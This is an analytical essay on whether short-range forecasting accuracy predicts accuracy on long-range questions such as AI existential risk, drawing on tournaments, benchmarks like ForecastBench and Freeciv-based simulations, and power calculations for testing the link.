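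The proliferation experts beat the generalists at 25 years, even though none of them could have learned from a scored set of 25-year nuclear forecasts. They seem to have learned what they needed from studying how states acquire weapons. This shows that people can be good at long-range questions without long-range feedback, but it is evidence for the value of subject knowledge, not of general forecasting practice.

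A deeper objection is that short-range questions mostly reward people who follow the news closely, while questions about decades depend on a person's model of how the world works. In the forecasts of nuclear war that Tetlock collected in 1997, worldview mattered more as the horizon grew. He asked the 34 forecasters whether nuclear deterrence was fragile or robust. The table gives the correlation between that opinion and their forecasts, and the share of the variation in forecasts that the opinion accounts for.

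| Horizon | Correlation with seeing deterrence as robust | Share of differences accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −0.55 | 30% |
| 25 years | −0.68 | 46% |
| 50 years | −0.72 | 52% |
| 100 years | −0.77 | 59% |

More than half of the disagreement among 100-year forecasts is associated with a single theoretical belief about deterrence. That belief did not correlate with the same people's forecasts of which countries would get nuclear weapons, so scoring those forecasts would reveal very little about whose view of deterrence was right.

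Hadshar reports a survey that XPT participants answered after the tournament. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.225% and the experts' was 2%, a ninefold gap. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, still a sixfold gap. Short-range questions about AI progress can help show who is right about when such systems will arrive, but most of the disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

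The philosopher Joe Carlsmith met the same problem when superforecasters reviewed his argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He had estimated the chance at 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, and *Superforecasting the premises* reports that the superforecasters arrived at 1%. He had given a 40% probability to the premise that AI failures would grow until they disempowered humanity, and they gave it 5%. No question that resolves within a year or two comes close to testing that premise.

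Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Giving their view equal weight would have moved him from 5% to 3%, and giving it a quarter of the weight would have moved him to 4%. The superforecasters' answers also depended on the question. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it came, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, although by 2200 rather than 2070.

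People who think skill does carry over can reply that good models of the world exist and last. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions may be enough to reproduce the proliferation experts' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it feels that its existence is threatened, and whether alliances could reassure it or sanctions and aid could persuade it to stop. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. But most of the generalists in the study, though well educated and informed about world affairs, had no such model. A high score on mixed short-range questions would not have identified the people who did.

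Finally, forecasters may not try as hard on long-range questions. Sempere observes that forecasting platforms reward answering many questions quickly and pay badly or not at all, so most people forecast as a hobby and spend little time on each question. Forecasters who want to win prizes also have a reason to predict that transformative AI won't happen, because a prize would be worth very little if AI made everyone extremely rich. The XPT avoided some of these problems by rewarding participants for predicting each other's long-range answers. Hadshar says that skill at predicting others' answers correlates with short-range accuracy, but that nobody knows whether it correlates with long-range accuracy.

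### When a record should count for more

A record deserves more weight when its questions are close in subject to the one at stake. Tetlock and colleagues found that proliferation experts, forecasting five years ahead, gave probabilities of at least 30% in only 4% of the cases where no proliferation followed. Acting on those forecasts would have caused few false alarms, although the experts' successes at that range all came from one country, Pakistan. A good record on AI benchmarks should likewise move belief about what AI systems will be able to do in the early 2030s. It should have much less effect on belief about how governments will respond, since Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up far better than his political ones.

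Independent questions also make a record more informative, even when the events are rare. Suppose the forecasters who say 2% and 0% a year each apply their number to 100 unrelated risks instead of one. Over three years, the first expects about six of the events to happen. If none does, the odds on the 2% view are multiplied by 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.002, compared with 0.94 for a single risk. If even one happens, that rules out the 0% view. Insurers can judge forecasts of house fires this way, but nobody has 100 unrelated chances to observe the arrival of transformative AI.

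A record should count for less when one extreme event could overturn it. The ranking of Tetlock's nuclear forecasters would have reversed if a war had broken out, so their scores are a poor guide to who understood the risk. Forecasts of spending on AI data centers don't have this problem, because an ordinary year gives useful information about their accuracy.

Some decisions don't require choosing between forecasters. Hadshar reports that the XPT surveys asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers to reduce existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the danger differed widely.

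Clancy's question about speeding up science is harder because the answer depends on whose forecasts he uses. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average risk 70.5 times the superforecasters' figure. Giving the superforecasters 60% of the weight because of their better record lowers that only to 56.6 times, a reduction of about a fifth.

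## How can the link be tested without waiting decades?

How much weight a short-range record deserves depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between true short-range and long-range skill, which nobody has measured. Measuring ρ directly for ten-year forecasts takes ten years, but partial results arrive sooner, and several indirect methods give some answer within days or months.

### The same people and questions at four dates

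In the direct test, a group of forecasters answers the same questions on the same day for dates 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead. Researchers rank the forecasters by accuracy once the one-year outcomes are known, then compare that ranking with the rankings at 3, 5 and 10 years. Because everyone answers on the first day, people who later drop out or die still get a ten-year score.

If the questions ask whether something will happen by each date, one early event can settle all four, as Pakistan's 1998 test did in the proliferation study. Asking for a level on each date is better, but a jump in oil prices in year two may still affect the price in year ten. It is safest for each later question to cover only what changes after the previous date, such as whether the price will rise between 2031 and 2036.

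A version of this test is already running. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that compares people with AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Many of its questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, come from public data, and forecasters answer each of these for eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. In 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters each answered 20 questions drawn at random from a pool of 200.

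The published results stop at 180 days. Up to then, the median superforecaster forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best AI system. The ten-year answers are due in 2034, but the project may not still be running then, since its grant covers it until at least mid-2027. The questions are also a poor match for AI. Many are about share prices or chess ratings, and a low correlation between short-range and long-range accuracy on those might only mean that little about them could be predicted ten years ahead.

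### How many people would it take?

A standard formula gives the number of forecasters needed to detect a correlation of size r:

n = (2.8 / arctanh(r))² + 3

The 2.8 gives a study 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, so it would detect a real correlation of that size four times out of five. Detecting r = 0.3 takes 85 people. But noisy scores shrink the observed correlation by a factor equal to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and a smaller correlation takes many more people to detect.

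| True correlation | Reliability of short-range scores | Reliability of long-range scores | Correlation in the data | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 1,090 |

With the Good Judgment Project's mix of people and questions, reaching a reliability of 0.3 takes about 7 independent questions per person, 0.6 takes 25 and 0.71 takes 40. Asking each person 40 good questions at both horizons therefore cuts the number of people needed from 170 to 60.

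Detecting a link also takes fewer people than measuring its strength. If 170 people produced a correlation of 0.21 in the second row's conditions, the true correlation, ρ, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.83. Someone two standard deviations ahead at short range would then have an expected long-range lead of between 0.2 and 1.3 standard deviations, which covers most of the range already in dispute. Estimating ρ to within 0.1 would take nearly 2,000 people.

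ForecastBench might be large enough to detect a link. About half of the questions it gave people came from data sets, so each person answered roughly ten of these at every horizon. This gives a person's score at each horizon a reliability of about 0.38, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.19. Detecting a correlation of that size takes about 215 people, and 539 took part.

### What resolves, and when

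| Date | Forecasts that resolve | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | LEAP's questions about 2026 | about 1 year |
| 2027 | ForecastBench's 2024 human forecasts | 3 years |
| 2029 | ForecastBench's 2024 human forecasts | 5 years |
| 2030 | LEAP's questions about 2030 | about 5 years |
| 2030 | The XPT's second batch | 8 years |
| 2034 | ForecastBench's 2024 human forecasts | 10 years |
| 2040 | LEAP's questions about 2040 | about 15 years |

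The next test on relevant subjects will be the XPT's second batch of questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these cover US spending on computer research, the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, labor force participation in rich countries, and the rise in global temperature, among other subjects. The institute wants to know whether the people who forecast most accurately over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk from everyone else. On the first batch, it found almost no correlation between accuracy and those views.

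The XPT could easily miss a link between its first two batches. If the first batch has the reliability of 0.37 suggested earlier and the second has a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.17. With the 109 or so people who finished, the study would have about a 40% chance of detecting it. The batches also share subjects, including the cost of green hydrogen. A forecaster who expected cheap hydrogen by 2024 probably expected it by 2030 too, so one mistaken belief could lower both scores and make skill look more persistent than it is. The second batch also has a horizon of only eight years, which is still medium-range.

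LEAP has more people and repeats its survey, so each round starts a new set of forecasts. Researchers should wait for each question's deadline before scoring it, to avoid early-resolution bias. A larger problem is that the outcomes of AI questions tend to move together. If each person's answers at each horizon amount to two independent questions, the reliability is 0.11, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.055, and detecting it would take about 2,600 people. Adding questions that depend less on the speed of AI progress, such as those on regulation or energy prices, would help more than recruiting more experts.

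### Predicting other forecasters

Researchers can score a forecast about 2100 now if they base the score on other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast.

Forecasters who are rewarded only when their answers match could all settle on a lazy answer. Suppose three people estimate how many people will die in pandemics over the next century, and win a prize only if their estimates match. They could all say zero without doing any research. But if they know that one of them always researches the question carefully, and they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number, the others must also do the research to win.

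The paper tested this in an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to be rewarded for predicting other forecasters, rewarded for predicting real outcomes, or, in a control group, not rewarded for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In a second study, teams of superforecasters used the method of predicting other forecasters to rank 13 US policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged on a ranking, but nobody can check it because the country had only one pandemic response.

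The experiment shows that people can put in as much effort when rewarded for predicting each other as when rewarded for predicting real events. *Telling the Future* reports that scores for predicting each other rate forecasters' skill almost as well as scores against real outcomes.

In their plan for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues propose "shadowing", in which forecasters also predict the other team's answer to every long-range question. This gives forecasters feedback within days. The researchers treat scores on these predictions as imperfect proxies that deserve trust only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real outcomes.

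The method has two weaknesses at long range. It relies on forecasters chosen for their strong records, so it already assumes that their skill carries over to long-range questions, which is what needs testing. It also assumes that careful research leads people to the same answer, which it doesn't on AI risk. A whole group can be wrong together, as when the XPT's superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the result that AI achieved on the MATH benchmark. Someone who gave it a 60% chance would have earned a better Brier score against the outcome, 0.16 compared with the superforecasters' 0.82. Scored on distance from the superforecasters, the same person would have received a penalty of 0.26 for saying 60% and almost none for saying 9%.

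The XPT can test this method in 2030. Its participants have scores from 2022 for how well they predicted each other's forecasts, and scores for accuracy on the first batch of questions. If the 2022 scores are the better predictor of accuracy on the 2030 questions, there would be a case for using them on questions about 2100.

### Crux questions

A crux is a near-term question whose answer would change someone's view of a distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030 in a project with 22 people, half worried about AI and half skeptical. The skeptics were mostly superforecasters. The best crux the two groups shared was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close about one percentage point of the gap between the groups' forecasts.

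For at least half of the people on each side, the project found a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The institute illustrates this with two hypothetical people, who each have a crux with a 20% chance of happening.

| | Risk by 2100 now | If the crux happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

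Each person's two possible answers average out to their current estimate, as they should. Most likely, the crux won't happen and each person will move slightly further in the direction they already leaned.

The two sides also had different cruxes. The worried group's best ones were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about whether lethal technologies would appear or AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both, although they are very common topics in AI forecasting surveys.

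A crux tests a worldview rather than a forecaster's skill. If METR reports dangerous capabilities, that is evidence for the worldview of everyone who expected them, including people who forecast badly on everything else. This inference is useful because it doesn't require skill to carry over from one horizon to another. But 22 forecasts on one crux share a single outcome, so they can't be used to rank forecasters. Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of early-warning questions that are each closely linked to the long-range outcome but only weakly linked to each other, which would give several separate pieces of evidence.

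Even a good cluster may not separate views that differ mainly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The institute leaves open how much to trust one side's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

### AI forecasters as test subjects

People are slow and expensive to test, and few will answer a thousand questions. AI systems will answer that many, and some now forecast about as well as the best people. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best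 bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, down from 20 a year earlier. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.26 points, though four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot.

These results all come from short-range forecasts. Metaculus's spring tournament had 173 bots, but its questions resolved between January and May. ForecastBench's comparison with people uses superforecaster answers from 2024, and the institute planned a new round for the fall of 2026.

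In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points to another problem. When GPT-4.5 was given prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The company has an interest in human forecasters looking better, but the correlation comes from the benchmark's own team. A system that copies market prices could top a short-range ranking yet have little to copy on ten-year questions, where markets are thin. Anyone using AI systems to measure ρ would have to withhold market prices from them.

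With thousands of independent questions, each system's score would have a reliability close to 1, but the number of different systems limits the test. A study of 30 systems has 80% power only for correlations of about 0.49 or more, and 30 models from seven companies vary less than 30 unrelated people would.

### Questions about the past

Researchers could avoid the wait by asking for forecasts about a period that is already over, provided the forecasters don't know what happened. With human forecasters, this rules out most famous events. For example, someone asked today to forecast nuclear proliferation as if it were 1997 would probably know that Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

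The training data of AI systems covers even more history. Karger and colleagues, who built ForecastBench to avoid this problem, explain that a model's training cutoff date is only an estimate, and that later training may add newer facts. Developers also profit from high scores. A clean ten-year test on past events would need a capable model trained on nothing written in the past ten years.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, got around this by removing the labels from real data. They asked up to 30 AI models to continue plain series of numbers, taken from events including measles outbreaks in American states from 1928 to 1962, the US housing boom before 2006 and 12 periods of hyperinflation. For each future value, the models gave five percentiles, from the 10th (the value they estimated the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below) to the 90th.

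More capable models, as measured by an index of general benchmarks, made more accurate measles forecasts two weeks ahead, with a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy. At 16 weeks the correlation was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation was also negative for house prices three years ahead (−0.67) and for hyperinflation one to four years ahead (−0.59).

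The cause was exponential growth that later reversed. More capable models recognised the trend and raised their high estimates to follow it. When the team simulated series that grew in a straight line before a crash, more capable models did better, as usual. On Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the rise but still gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

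The same reversal could happen with AI, where forecasters have to decide how long an exponential trend will last. But the researchers chose the housing and hyperinflation data because those trends had broken, so the measles result, which uses every season with adequate data, is better evidence of how often the reversal happens. When the researchers named the country and start date, more capable models did better on COVID-19 cases but not on hyperinflation.

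### Replaying the future in a game

In a simulated world, the answers can't leak to the forecaster because they don't exist until the computer runs the simulation. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. The researchers stop each game at turn 60, give the forecaster a report on the state of the world, and ask what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. They then continue the game to get the answer to every question.

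Among nine leading models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for those 210 turns ahead. The team also compared 30 models' accuracy in the game with their accuracy on ForecastBench's real-world questions. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings at each horizon.

| Turns ahead | Correlation with real-world ranking |
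|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.33 |
| 120 | 0.24 |
| 150 | 0.17 |
| 180 | 0.36 |
| 210 | 0.48 |

The link between short-range and long-range accuracy weakens to nearly zero as the horizon grows, then partly recovers. The recovery may be chance, because with only 30 models, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. The questions also come from just 11 games, so thousands of answers depend on a few histories. Still, the table is the closest thing so far to a measurement of how well a real short-range record predicts accuracy at longer horizons, and it shows no reversal of the link.

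The scoring method can change that conclusion. Merrill and colleagues used the same kind of game but asked for percentiles, as with the measles data. The correlation between capability and accuracy fell from 0.67 at the shortest horizon to −0.42 at the longest. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better overall (correlation 0.45).

Most of the human records discussed so far consist of yes-or-no questions, which may hide the errors that matter most at long range. Suppose a treasury holds 1,000 gold and ends at 800. Two forecasters who both gave a 60% chance that it would end above 1,000 get the same Brier score, even if one put the 90th percentile at 3,000 and the other at 50,000. The standard penalty for a 90th percentile that is too high is a tenth of the overshoot, which is 220 for the first forecaster and 4,920 for the second. ForecastBench planned to add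 percentile questions in the fall of 2026.

Games also allow a fair test of forecasts about rare events. Lee and colleagues suggest playing the same starting position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event occurs. In 1,000 replays, a forecaster who gives a disaster a 3% chance expects about 30 disasters, and one who gives it a 0.38% chance expects about four. The count would show which forecaster was closer. Real events cannot show this because history up to 2100 will happen only once.

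*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a second Freeciv benchmark, tests whether forecasting skill carries over to what-if questions. The researchers ran 11 models on 475 worlds. They changed one thing in a saved game, such as a civilization's treasury, and asked the models what would differ as a result. Models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not consistently good at this. In the main setting, nine of the 11 did clearly worse than a forecaster who always predicted no effect, because they expected large effects even from changes that hardly mattered. Decisions about AI policy depend on what-if questions like these, and an ordinary forecasting record may be a poor guide to how well a forecaster answers them.

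There is still little evidence from human forecasters in Freeciv. In Lee and colleagues' pilot, ten people answered 24 questions, and their average forecast did no better than giving every option equal probability. A few hundred people forecasting the same games could complete the matched-horizon test in weeks. However, the test would measure only how skill changes as forecasts reach further ahead, because every game has fixed rules and computer opponents, whereas transformative AI might change the rules.
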